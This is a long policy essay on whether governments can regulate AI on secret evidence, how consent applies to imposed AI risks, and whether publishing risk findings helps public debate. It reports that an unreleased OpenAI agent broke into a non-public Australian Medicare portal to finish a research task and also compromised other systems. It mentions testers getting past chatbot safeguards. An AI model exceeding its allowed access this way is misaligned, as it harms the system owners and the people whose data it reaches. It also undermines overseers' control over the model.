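Misuse is the hardest problem. The children hurt by the Tread+ and the babies who died in the Rock 'n Play weren't the buyers, but a warning could protect them because their parents wanted them to be safe. The person most likely to use Brindle's chatbot to harm others would be its user, and warning that user would protect nobody.

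## Can a government regulate AI on evidence it will not show?

A warning does not stop a user who means harm, so a government that fears misuse will probably restrict the product itself. A US agency that does this through an ordinary regulation must usually show the public the studies behind it, but it can often avoid that duty by choosing another legal route. The Commerce Department did so in June 2026, when it sent Anthropic a private letter that led the company to switch off two models worldwide.

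### Why agencies must show their data

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 sets the default procedure for federal regulations. An agency publishes a notice of the proposed rule, invites written comments from anyone, considers them, and issues the final rule with a short statement of its basis and purpose. People harmed by the rule can then sue, and a court will strike it down if it is "arbitrary" or "capricious". The act does not explicitly require agencies to publish their data, but judges added that requirement in the 1970s, reasoning that people can't usefully comment on evidence they have not seen.

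The leading case was about cement dust. In 1971 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limited new cement plants to 0.30 pounds of dust per ton of material fed into the kiln. It said tests at existing plants showed that the limit could be met, but manufacturers did not get the details of those tests until April 1972, four months after the rule became final. One company gave them to an engineer, Ralph Striker, who calculated that a plant the EPA had recorded at 0.202 pounds had actually emitted about 0.404, which would break the limit.

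In *Portland Cement Association v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court that hears many challenges to regulations, wrote that an agency should not base a rule on data if only the agency knows critical parts of it. The court sent the EPA's rule back so that the agency could answer a critic. The EPA did, and the court upheld the rule in 1975.

Four years after the cement ruling, a court in New York went further. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had set minimum heat and salt levels for smoked fish after cases of botulism, a deadly form of food poisoning. The agency had traced the cases to fish from inland waters, according to Quimbee's case summary, *United States v. Nova Scotia Food Products Corp*. A company that smoked whitefish objected that so much heat would make its product unsaleable. In *U.S. v. Nova Scotia Food Products Corp* (1977), the Second Circuit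 refused to enforce the rule against the company because the FDA had not disclosed its scientific data or answered this objection.

### Redacted studies

The case closest to a redacted safety report is the D.C. Circuit's *American Radio Relay League, Incorporated v. Federal Communications Commission* (2008). The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had let companies provide broadband over power lines, and amateur radio operators feared that this would drown out their signals. The FCC judged the risk "low", partly based on five field studies by its own engineers. It released those studies, with passages blacked out, only after it had issued the rule.

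The judges read the missing passages in private and found summaries of test data, scientific recommendations and comments on the studies' methods. They ruled that the FCC couldn't rely on a study while hiding parts that might contain contrary evidence, and ordered it to publish the full versions for comment. The FCC did so in 2009 and still kept most of its rule two years later, so disclosure doesn't have to defeat a regulation.

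The ruling has three limits that would matter for AI. The first is that a challenger must show that the secrecy did some harm, usually by explaining what it could have usefully said about the hidden material. The radio operators could do this because the FCC had left the headings visible, including "New Information Arguing for Caution on HF BPL" (high-frequency broadband over power lines). If the FCC had blacked out the headings too, the operators would have had a much weaker case.

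An agency may also keep an inconvenient study out of the record by declining to rely on it, as Judge David Tatel, who agreed with the ruling, wrote. The FCC's only argument for keeping the passages confidential was that they were internal staff opinions, so the court did not decide what happens when the data are classified.

### The case against the duty

In *Vermont Yankee* (1978), a nuclear power case, the Supreme Court ruled that courts may not require agencies to follow rulemaking procedures beyond those in the Administrative Procedure Act, though agencies may choose to do so. Brett Kavanaugh, then a judge on the D.C. Circuit, argued in the radio case that the duty to publish data violates this rule, and wrote that one searches the act's text "in vain" for such a duty. He followed the earlier decisions only because they bound him, but conceded that disclosure may sometimes be good policy.

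His practical objection was that judges had turned a quick procedure into a "laborious, seemingly never-ending process" that stops agencies from responding to new problems. That is a serious worry for AI, since a rule that takes two years to write might be finished after the models it was meant for have gone out of use.

The majority replied that *Vermont Yankee* had struck down procedures with no basis in any statute, whereas the disclosure duty gives meaning to the public's right to comment under the act. Tatel relied on another section, which tells courts to review "the whole record". His argument is harder to answer, because a judge can hardly decide whether a rule is arbitrary after seeing only the evidence that supports the agency. But a judge could meet much of his concern by reading a secret study in private, which would do little for the public.

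The Supreme Court, where Kavanaugh has sat since 2018, appears never to have ruled directly on the duty to disclose the data behind a proposed rule, and might well abolish it. Congress can remove the doubt by writing the duty into a statute, as it did for most air pollution rules in 1977. Under the Clean Air Act, the EPA must publish a summary of the data behind a proposed rule and the methods it used to obtain and analyse them. An AI law could copy that wording.

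### Ways around the duty

An agency has several lawful ways to avoid showing its evidence. The Administrative Procedure Act exempts rules from its notice-and-comment requirements to the extent that they involve a military or foreign affairs function. It also exempts policy statements and rules about government contracts, and lets an agency skip the comment period for "good cause", such as an emergency.

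The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 goes further than these exemptions. It exempts most decisions made under it from ordinary court challenges as well as the comment process. Someone who objects to an export control can still argue in court that officials exceeded their legal powers or violated the Constitution, but that is much harder than showing that they ignored evidence.

Officials can also ask companies to limit their products. In June 2026 OpenAI agreed, at the government's request, to limit its forthcoming models to partners that the government had vetted. According to Protect Democracy, the government issued no public order. The White House's voluntary testing framework works similarly. A company that objects to such a request has no rule to challenge, and citizens have even less basis for a challenge.

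| Route | Must the agency show its evidence first? | Can a court review the decision? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regulation | Yes, under the cement and radio cases | Yes |
| Rule under the military or foreign affairs exception | No | Usually, including whether the exception applies |
| Emergency rule for "good cause" | No | Yes, including whether there was good cause |
| Guidance or policy statement | No | Usually only if it binds people in practice |
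| Export-control letter | No | Only on narrow grounds |
| Request to a company | No | Hardly ever |

### The order of 12 June 2026

At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply or face civil and criminal penalties, according to a lawsuit described in TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*. The company couldn't reliably sort users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. The UK AI Security Institute lost access while it was testing them, as The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reported.

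The government published neither the order nor its reasons. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the department regularly uses such private letters to tell a company that it now needs a licence for particular exports. Most earlier letters concerned computer chips and chip-making equipment bound for China, and none had cut off an AI model's foreign users worldwide.

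The public had to piece together the reasons from two conflicting accounts, which *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets side by side. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had shown how to get past Fable's safeguards. He said the method could make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the tester had found a narrow technique that exposed a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, Anthropic also said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position.

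A fairly simple test would do much to settle the dispute over the risk finding. An independent tester could run the same technique on Fable 5 and its rivals and report whether Fable 5 gave more dangerous help. The report could leave out the technique itself, but neither side published one.

Rozenshtein, a law professor, thought the legal basis "facially plausible" but said it depended on what the government was trying to control. A model's weights, the billions of numbers that make it up, fit export law best. But ordinary users never receive the weights, so a control on them would mainly have affected Anthropic's foreign employees. Dangerous answers might count as controlled technology if they helped someone build a cyber weapon. A ban on all foreign use is the hardest to justify, because export controls have not traditionally covered the remote use of software. In January, the House of Representatives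 had passed a bill that would extend the controls to remote use.

Bloomberg published the letter four days after the order. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* found that the letter cited a regulation on military-intelligence uses in countries including Russia and China, although the order covered foreigners of every nationality. The letter did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. It also cited a power to impose "interim controls" on emerging technology. The section of the 2018 act that grants this power requires a comment period when officials identify such technologies, and no such process for Anthropic's models appears to be public.

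The essay mainly questioned whether a foreigner who types a question into a chatbot receives an export. Under the department's own rules, potential access to a technology does not count as releasing it. The department's best answer may be distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the replies. The essay called this a stretch because the rules exempt a comparable case. Programmers can sometimes reconstruct a program's human-readable code from the version that computers run, yet giving that version to a foreigner in the United States does not count as an export.

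Legion LegalTech, a Californian company that builds software for lawyers, sued on 23 June. Its team included Canadian developers working from Canada, who could no longer use the models its product relied on. According to MLex, Legion argued that the order exceeded the export-control law. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Legion dropped the case, as confirmed in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) from Spencer Fane, Legion's law firm. No judge ruled on whether the order was lawful or whether the evidence supported it.

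Acting quickly and without explanation was reasonable if the flaw was as grave as Sacks said, because a comment period would have advertised it for months. That defence no longer applied when the controls ended. Once the department was satisfied that foreigners could safely use the models, it could have explained what the tester found and what had changed, but it seems not to have done so.

### Secret evidence against a named company

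The Constitution gives a company some protection even where the Administrative Procedure Act does not. In 2012 Ralls, a firm owned by two Chinese nationals, bought several wind-farm projects in Oregon near airspace that the US Navy uses for training. President Obama ordered it to sell them, on the advice of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign purchases for security risks. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), the D.C. Circuit held that the government had taken Ralls's property without due process. Officials had to tell the company what they planned to do, show it the unclassified evidence and let it reply, but they could withhold the classified evidence.

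Anthropic could have made a similar argument in June, since it apparently received a deadline but little evidence. But the right in *Ralls* belongs to the property's owner. A customer like Legion would have had more trouble claiming it, and a member of the public who wondered whether Fable 5 was dangerous could not claim it at all. Under the cement ruling, anyone may see the data.

Courts sometimes uphold government decisions based on evidence that the losing side never sees. *Jifry v. FAA* (2004) concerned two Saudi pilots who lost their American licences because officials considered them security risks. The appeals court read the classified file in private and ruled against the pilots. It also accepted that the threat of terrorism was good cause for skipping public comment on the rules behind the revocations.

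A 2024 law banned TikTok from the United States unless its Chinese owner sold it, and the government defended the law partly with classified evidence that TikTok's lawyers couldn't read. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025 but said it had relied only on the public record. That record showed how much data the app collected from some 170 million Americans, and that Chinese law could compel its owner to hand data over. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote separately to welcome the decision not to consider the classified evidence, because he thought such evidence raised obvious constitutional concerns. The government won without it, which suggests that officials sometimes need secret evidence less than they think.

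Judges can also reject a security claim when the law lets them examine it. In a separate dispute, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use Claude for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. Judge Rita Lin ruled in August that officials had illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). The government was expected to fight the ruling.

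European law requires more of the state. The European Union froze the assets of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, in 2001 because a United Nations committee had linked him to al-Qaeda. In *Kadi II* (2013), the EU's Court of Justice held that the authorities must give such a person at least a summary of the reasons, and must back at least one reason with evidence if he contests them. They may show sensitive evidence to the judges alone. The judges decide whether the secrecy is justified, and can consider whether a summary would do instead. If the secrecy isn't justified and the authorities still refuse to disclose the evidence, the judges must ignore it. The court found no evidence to support any of the allegations against Kadi.

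The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission order a company to withdraw a general-purpose model from the market. A company that received such an order could presumably rely on *Kadi II*, but the judges might require less of the Commission because removing a chatbot is less serious than freezing a person's assets for years.

### When a demand for openness blocks protection

A strict duty to publish everything can also stop a government from protecting people. In January 2021, in the last weeks of Donald Trump's first term, the EPA adopted a rule that supporters presented as an end to "secret science". The rule gave less weight to studies of how much of a pollutant harms people if outsiders could not get the data to check the results. Some of the most important studies of air pollution rest on medical records that researchers had promised to keep private, so the rule would have weakened the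 evidence for limits on pollution. Within a month, a federal judge in Montana found that the EPA had wrongly treated the rule as a matter of internal procedure, and vacated it at the new administration's request.

An earlier bill in Congress, H.R. 4012, had a similar aim. House Science Committee Democrats warned that it would let a company whose own research found harm from its product keep the finding out of a regulation by refusing to give the EPA its data. Brindle could do the same with its novice trial under a law that barred officials from relying on evidence they couldn't publish in full.

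The duty that judges created is milder. The D.C. Circuit held in 2002 that the EPA could rely on published studies without obtaining and releasing the raw data behind them. For AI, this suggests that an agency should have to publish results and methods, which are what a critic like Striker needs, but not every participant's notes or a pathogen's name.

### A ban based on a classified trial

Suppose Congress creates a Model Safety Office with the power to ban dangerous AI models from public release. A state weapons laboratory runs a trial for the office, using a procedure so close to real weapons work that the details are classified. Of 30 novices with only the internet, 6 succeed, compared with 15 of 30 who also have a powerful model without safeguards. The model has raised the success rate from 20 to 50 per cent. The office proposes to ban any model that raises the rate by 30 percentage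 points or more when tested without safeguards. In its notice, the office says only that "classified trials" support the threshold.

Brindle's model raised the success rate by 45 points in the company's own trial, so the ban would cover it. Brindle could challenge the rule in several ways.

Brindle's best argument is that the office set a precise threshold using a very rough measurement. With only 30 people in each group, the true effect of the laboratory's model could, by the usual statistical estimate, lie anywhere from about 7 to 53 points. But Brindle can make this argument only if it knows the group sizes and results, which the office would say are classified. No court appears to have decided whether classification excuses an agency from the duty to publish, and the radio case leaves the question open.

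Brindle could also object, without seeing any secret evidence, that the rule ignores safeguards even though the public only ever gets the model with its filter. The office would need to answer this, perhaps by noting that an outside firm once got past Brindle's filter. If the office had skipped the comment period by claiming a military function, Brindle could argue that selling a chatbot to civilians is not a military function. A patients' group might instead argue that the rule is too lenient because a model that helps novices by 25 points is also too dangerous to sell, and it would need the same numbers to make its case.

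The office could protect the weapons details and still publish a summary with:

- the kind of task, and why it is a good substitute for making a weapon, without the pathogen's name or the laboratory steps
- the results, 6 of 30 and 15 of 30, with the margin of error
- which model it tested, that the safeguards were off, and how much help the novices had in using it
- why it chose 30 points and which other thresholds it considered
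- any contrary results and disagreements among its scientists
- what it has withheld, on what legal ground, and who outside the office has read it

The contrary results matter most legally, because the FCC lost in court for withholding similar passages. A summary like this would probably satisfy a judge who accepted that the rest was properly classified, though no ruling guarantees it. The office could also let experts with security clearance read the full study and comment on the companies' behalf.

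The safest course would be to repeat the trial with a harmless procedure that needs the same skills, as Brindle did, and publish the new trial in full. If the results were similar, a judge could uphold the ban without using the classified file, as the Supreme Court did with TikTok.

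## Can people consent to AI risks that are secret or that others impose on them?

An agency that publishes the evidence behind a rule gives people a chance to object, but it doesn't obtain their agreement to the risk. Medicine has a stricter standard, informed consent, which chatbot users' agreement rarely meets even when the company hides nothing. Most of the people a dangerous chatbot could harm don't use it, and nobody asks for their consent.

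### What medicine means by consent

In *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986), the ethicists Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp distinguish two senses of informed consent. The first is compliance with an institution's rules, such as getting a signature on a hospital form. In the second, a person knowingly permits something. She must substantially understand what she is permitting, be largely free of other people's control, and intend to permit it. A patient who signs a form she hasn't understood has consented only in the first sense. Doctors have to disclose risks because most patients couldn't otherwise understand them.

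In *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), a surgeon operated on a 19-year-old's back without mentioning a risk of paralysis that he put at about 1 per cent, and the young man was left partly paralysed. The D.C. Circuit held that doctors must disclose any risk that a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably think significant, even if doctors do not customarily mention it. OpenAI, by contrast, decides for itself which of its outside testers' findings are relevant enough to report.

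Onora O'Neill points out in *Autonomy and Trust in Bioethics* (2002) and later work that people consent to something under a particular description. Someone who gives blood for "medical research" hasn't agreed to a study of her own chances of dementia, even if that turns out to be the research. O'Neill also doubts that patients need to absorb every detail. She thinks consent mainly protects people from deception and coercion, so they need honest answers, control over how much they hear, and the freedom to withdraw. Her argument is a reply to the common defence of secrecy that hardly anyone would read a long system card, because a surgeon who lies about the surgical literature wrongs patients even though most of them don't read it.

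### What users agree to

Terms of service would fail these tests even if companies kept no secrets. The communication researchers Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch invited 543 students to join a fictitious social network called NameDrop. About three-quarters skipped the privacy policy, and those who opened the terms of service spent an average of less than a minute on them. Nearly all missed clauses that required them to give up their first-born child as payment and let the company share their data with the National Security Agency, so they could hardly have agreed to them.

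Longer or clearer terms of service would help only a little, because they mostly cover who owns the content, what users may not do and how far the company limits its liability, and they don't give test scores. A user who read all the terms for Brindle, a fictional chatbot company, would learn that the chatbot "may make mistakes", which could mean anything from a wrong date in an essay to advice to take a fatal dose of medicine.

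Suppose Brindle's tests show that its chatbot recommends an unsafe dose in answer to 2 of every 100 questions about medicines. Suppose they also show, as the company's laboratory trial did, that the model greatly helps novices with the skills needed to grow a pathogen. A father who knew the first result could call a pharmacist about his daughter's fever instead of asking the chatbot. If Brindle hides that result, he takes a risk he would have refused, and his consent is worthless in much the same way as the young man's in *Canterbury*.

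The father has no such choice with the second result. He can delete the app, but a stranger with bad intentions can keep using it, so the father's chance of dying in an outbreak stays the same. Informed consent in the medical sense therefore covers only the risks that a user could avoid by not using the product. The father still has a strong interest in the laboratory result as a voter, and perhaps as a customer who would rather not pay a careless company.

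Consent also requires that people be able to refuse. Most people can stop using a chatbot at any moment, unlike a patient under anaesthetic, but an employee whose firm has built Brindle's chatbot into its software may not be free to turn it down. Choosing a safer rival is harder. In covert tests in spring 2026, investigators from the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, got past the safeguards of Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT. According to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026), the detailed findings don't identify which product did what. The office agreed with Anthropic that it had run too few trials to compare the products, so attributing results to each one might have misled people.

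### People who never used the product

Suppose chatbots like Brindle create a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that somebody misuses one to kill 10 million people. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.

A 1 in 10,000 chance each year of 10 million deaths gives an expected toll of 1,000 deaths a year. Spread over some 8.2 billion people, that gives each person about a 1 in 8 million chance of dying this way in a given year. Road crashes kill about 1.2 million people a year worldwide, so the average person is more than a thousand times as likely to die in traffic. Over an 80-year life, the chatbot risk would add up to about 1 in 100,000. But the same person would have about a 0.8 per cent chance of being alive in the year when 10 million people died.

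OpenAI says ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users. If Brindle had as many, about 15 per cent of the people at risk would be users. About 850 of the 1,000 expected deaths each year would be among people who had never accepted Brindle's terms.

Individual decisions about whether to use the product don't reflect this risk. A user who considers her own safety weighs a useful product against a 1 in 8 million danger that hardly changes if she quits. If the risk rose in proportion to the number of users, her quitting would reduce expected deaths by less than a millionth of a death a year, spread across the whole planet, and almost none of the benefit would be hers. If each avoided death is worth about $10 million, near the figure American agencies use, the yearly harm comes to $10 billion, or about $8 per user. The average user would lose about $1 a year from her own exposure and nothing from everyone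 else's, so she would have no financial reason to take theirs into account.

The same arithmetic weakens the case for simply withdrawing the product. Many users would pay $8 a year for a chatbot, so on these numbers its benefits could easily exceed the expected harm. But if the chance were 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 10,000, the expected harm would be $800 per user. If Brindle said only that it takes safety seriously, neither users nor non-users could tell which case they were in. The laboratory trial would help, though it shows only how much the model assists a novice, not how many novices will try.

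Non-users also depend on what companies know about particular users. In April 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised for the company's failure to alert the police to an account it had banned in June 2025. Çıtak (2026) reported that the account was linked to a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The information was about one person, so it wasn't a risk finding about a model, and the apology doesn't establish that ChatGPT contributed to the attack. But neither a system card nor a product warning to the user would have protected the people of Tumbler Ridge.

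### The Medicare portal

An incident in Australia in 2026 did far less damage, but the record of who knew about it, and when, is unusually complete. OpenAI had asked an unreleased model, which lacked the full safeguards of its public products, to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. The model had trouble finding the answer, then found a way into the non-public part of a portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) quotes the company's account that the model ran commands, retrieved internal files and wrote files of its own. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that anyone's medical records were accessed.

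Much of the timeline comes from emails and text messages that the government released to parliament in November. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* sets them out. The dates are in Australian time, so some accounts place the breach on 18 June.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days after the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The model gets into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach | 54 |
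| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address meant for security tips from the public | 83 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office hears of it | 92 |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese tells the public | 97 |
| 6 October | OpenAI's chief strategy officer faces a parliamentary hearing | 109 |

Altman didn't mention the breach when he met the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, in early September. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, said at the hearing that Altman didn't yet know about it, although others in the company did, according to LBC's *OpenAI and Anthropic tell Australia they would welcome data breach rules*.

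Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that, according to Kwon, the company delayed because it wanted more of the facts before it contacted anyone. That is a respectable reason for a short wait, since a false alarm can do harm. But OpenAI's account was still inaccurate after the extra month. Its email of 10 September said it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials (passwords or keys), while its later public statement listed credentials among what the model had retrieved. Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI had learned it was better to inform people with partial information. He also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email.

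Officials also delayed disclosure. The agency that runs the portal confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening, so announcing the flaw after that could hardly have helped anyone attack the portal. Yet on 18 September the agency's head of information security wrote that he would ask OpenAI to agree that neither side would publish anything without the other's consent. Australians learned of the breach six days later, on 24 September.

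The portal held aggregated statistics, and Marles called the impact "relatively minor" (Information Age, *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*). But Australians could not have avoided even this small risk by staying off ChatGPT, because the model wasn't a public product. OpenAI had also compromised Hugging Face's systems in July, as The National (2026) reported, and by October it had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents.

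### Paying people for the risk

Since nobody can ask 8.2 billion people for permission, philosophers have looked for other conditions under which one person may fairly put another at risk. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), a defence of strong individual rights, Robert Nozick considered whether people may do dangerous things if they pay those they harm. He saw two main problems with this. If anyone could break a stranger's arm for a fixed payment, everybody would live in fear of it, and nobody would pay the people who were frightened but never attacked. The arm-breaker would also set the terms of a deal that the victim might have refused or accepted only at a higher price.

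When a company hides a danger, people don't know to fear it, so Nozick's argument about fear has the odd result that secrecy would count in favour of imposing the risk. His second argument avoids this problem, because a company that hides a risk takes away people's chance to refuse or bargain.

Paying people after the disaster in the example would also fail. At $10 million a life, compensation for 10 million deaths would be $100 trillion, close to a year's output of the world economy. Brindle would go bankrupt, and money can't compensate the dead. Paying in advance is more practical. On the invented numbers, each person would be due about $1.20 a year for their risk, and a levy of $8 on each user would cover everyone. But the levy would be the right size only if the probability were right, and Brindle holds some of the best evidence on that. A company that paid the levy would have a reason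 to keep alarming findings to itself.

### A fair exchange of risks

In *The Ethics of Risk* (2013), the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argues that everyone has a right not to be put at risk, but that exposing someone to a risk is acceptable if the exposure is part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. Drivers, for example, endanger one another, but most of them gain from being able to drive.

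Chatbots fit this pattern less well. A farmer who has never used one endangers nobody with it, so she has nothing to trade. She might still gain if AI leads to cheaper medicines or better weather forecasts, and a risk of 1 in 8 million would be small compared with the benefit of a new malaria drug. But Hansson's condition requires the system to be fair to her and to actually benefit her. Nobody has to show this before releasing a model. If the company also hides the size of the risk, the farmer's government can't work out whether she benefits overall.

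### Justification to each person

Contractualists hold that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Whoever creates a risk must therefore justify it to each person separately, and a large total benefit isn't enough. Johann Frick, in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015), judges a risk by each person's prospects beforehand. He imagines a virus that will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine would save them all but leave each with a permanent limp. Another would give each child a 99.9 per cent chance of complete protection and a 0.1 per cent chance of death. About 1,000 children would die if doctors chose the second, yet Frick thinks the choice can be justified to every child, because each had very good odds.

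On this view, the chatbot risk looks easy to defend, because almost any benefit outweighs a 1 in 8 million danger. Even the farmer would have only a weak complaint if she gained a little. Critics find this defense too easy, because a disaster would still have victims, and the low odds beforehand would be little comfort to them. The chatbot also differs from the vaccine, without which all the children would have died.

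Frick himself rejects some gambles that favour everyone in advance. A society might improve each citizen's life expectancy by choosing a few people by lot and forcing them into lethal medical experiments. He objects that officials would then have to do something to a particular person that they couldn't justify to that person. He therefore asks whether each stage of a plan can be justified separately. Applied to Brindle, this arguably means that a justification given at release may not be enough later. If the company discovers a month later that its filter fails, it has to justify continuing to sell the chatbot given the new odds, and outsiders can't ask for that justification unless they know about the discovery.

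James Lenman, in *Contractualism and Risk Imposition* (2008), puts more weight on how a person acts. Someone who accidentally harms a stranger may still be able to justify himself if he took reasonable care to avoid it. Brindle could tell a victim's family that it had tested the model, added a filter and repaired the flaw testers found. The family could accept that only if the record showed it was true. A company that had released the chatbot without repairing the flaw could tell them the same thing, and if the record were secret, the family could not tell the two companies apart.

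### Consent through an elected government

Hansson argued in *Informed Consent out of Context* (2006) that the medical model of informed consent doesn't transfer to decisions that affect a whole group, because it gives every individual a veto. One farmer could then block a technology that everyone else wanted. Elections avoid the veto by letting a majority decide. A British House of Commons committee recently took this approach to AI, saying that ministers, who answer to Parliament, must decide which risks society should accept, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. The committee found that each company currently applies its own thresholds and judges whether its own systems meet them.

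Kwon similarly told MPs in Sydney that "the representatives of society need to make more decisions". He had a point, even if his company might prefer one clear rule to repeated public apologies. LBC reported that the decision whether to notify Australia was entirely OpenAI's.

An elected government can consent for its citizens only if it knows the facts, and its citizens can hold it accountable for that decision only if they know them too. When JWS Research polled Australians in August, 44 per cent of respondents saw AI as a risk and 17 per cent as an opportunity, while the rest were conflicted or unsure, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). OpenAI learned of the Medicare breach that month, but neither the respondents nor their government had heard of it.

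European authorities may know things about AI incidents that the public does not. After OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki, the European Commission confirmed on 7 September that it had received the company's incident report. According to Fortune (2026), it would not say when. The AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents within 15 days and the most serious within two, so Europeans couldn't tell whether OpenAI had met the legal deadline.

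Albanese's government announced on 10 November that it would create an AI safety regulator and penalise companies that fail to report incidents rapidly. It accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it had ordered after the breach but did not release the full report, and Albanese suggested that national security was the reason (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*). Voters therefore know only part of the reasoning behind these plans. A parliamentary committee later proposed reporting deadlines, independent evaluation of models, a standing committee on AI and protection for information in incident reports. None of the committee's 46 recommendations changes the law by itself, according to *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026), a summary by the law firm Piper Alderman. How much the public would learn about incidents depends on how much of the reported information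 parliament decides to protect.

Consent is harder to obtain when risks cross borders. Adult Americans make up about 3 per cent of the world's population, yet their officials have by far the most power over OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Australians can elect a government that fines OpenAI or bars its products, but they have no vote on what the company does with an unreleased model in California. A majority can also consent to a risk that falls mainly on other people, as when American nuclear tests exposed residents downwind. Treaties or shared testing could give other countries some say if their governments receive the findings.

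### Nobody asked about cars

Sceptics reply that societies almost never ask for consent to a new technology, and that AI companies are doing what inventors have always done. Nobody polled pedestrians before the first cars appeared, and people who have never flown live under flight paths. If consent were required, they argue, we would have no electricity, and people would have died for lack of other inventions.

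This is a good argument against requiring every person's agreement, and few serious writers on risk require it. It is a much weaker argument for secrecy. People could see cars killing pedestrians, and they responded with speed limits, driving tests and compulsory insurance. Public knowledge of the harm gave them some of the control that consent would have given them. A misuse that might happen once in 10,000 years would not produce a run of small accidents to learn from, so the public would have to rely on test results instead.

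Some societies have let voters decide whether to accept a risky technology. In 1978 Austrians voted by 50.5 to 49.5 per cent against starting up the completed nuclear power station at Zwentendorf, and it never opened. The Swiss canton of Graubünden banned cars from its roads in 1900, and its voters refused several times to lift the ban. By 1925 they could see both the accidents and the convenience that cars had brought to neighbouring cantons, and that year they voted to let them in.

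## Does publishing risk findings improve public debate?

Voters in Graubünden could see for themselves what cars did, but few people will ever watch a test of whether a chatbot can help someone make a weapon. Publishing the result therefore improves public debate only if somebody reads it, understands it and can act on it. Research on older disclosure laws suggests that people use such information mostly when it is simple and bears on a choice they are about to make anyway, and system cards rarely meet either condition.

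### Factories and restaurants

In 1986, two years after the gas leak at Bhopal, Congress ordered American factories to report how much of about 300 toxic chemicals they released each year. The resulting public database, the Toxics Release Inventory, doesn't limit pollution, yet by the late 1990s reported releases were more than 40 per cent below the 1988 level. Part of the pressure seems to have come from investors. The economist James Hamilton found that when the first figures came out in June 1989, the companies listed lost an average of $4.1 million in stock market value that day. Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen later found that the firms whose shares fell most then cut their releases more than others in their industries.

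The true fall in pollution is probably smaller than reported. Nobody has comparable figures from before the law, and factories estimate their own releases. Plants also stop reporting a chemical once they use less than a set amount of it. Lori Bennear calculated that this threshold could explain up to 40 per cent of the reported decline in Massachusetts. Scott de Marchi and Hamilton found that the reported cuts didn't always show up in air monitor readings.

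In 1998, Los Angeles County introduced letter grades for hygiene that restaurants display in their windows. Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, compared the county with the rest of California before and after the change. Inspection scores rose by about 5 per cent, and hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20 per cent. According to the Transparency Policy Project, a research group at Harvard, the share of restaurants with an A grew from 58 to 83 per cent by 2003. Revenue rose by 5.7 per cent at restaurants with an A and fell by 1 per cent at those with a C.

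The health result has not held up well. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, repeated the analysis with more hospital data and new records of reported illnesses. One of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history had hit Southern California before the grades were introduced. Hospital admissions then fell sharply in 1998 in neighbouring counties too, although none of them had changed its grading. Jin and Leslie (2019) replied that the drop in Los Angeles was still pronounced compared with central and northern California, but acknowledged that it was insignificant compared with the rest of Southern California. The grades might have influenced restaurants in nearby counties, but that effect is hard to distinguish from the outbreak ending across the region at the same time.

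Ho and colleagues also point out that a few outbreaks cause most of the admissions, so chance can easily look like success in a short study. Better methods couldn't detect even a fairly large effect in these data, so the grades may have prevented illness without anyone being able to prove it.

There is better evidence that customers respond to published findings, and that presentation matters. *Digitizing Disclosure*, a study with the review site Yelp and the city of San Francisco, found that posting hygiene scores online cut people's intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12 per cent, relative to better ones. An alert that presented the same information more noticeably, shown only on the pages of the worst restaurants, cut those intentions by a further 9 per cent. Restaurants that received an alert were also less likely to receive a second.

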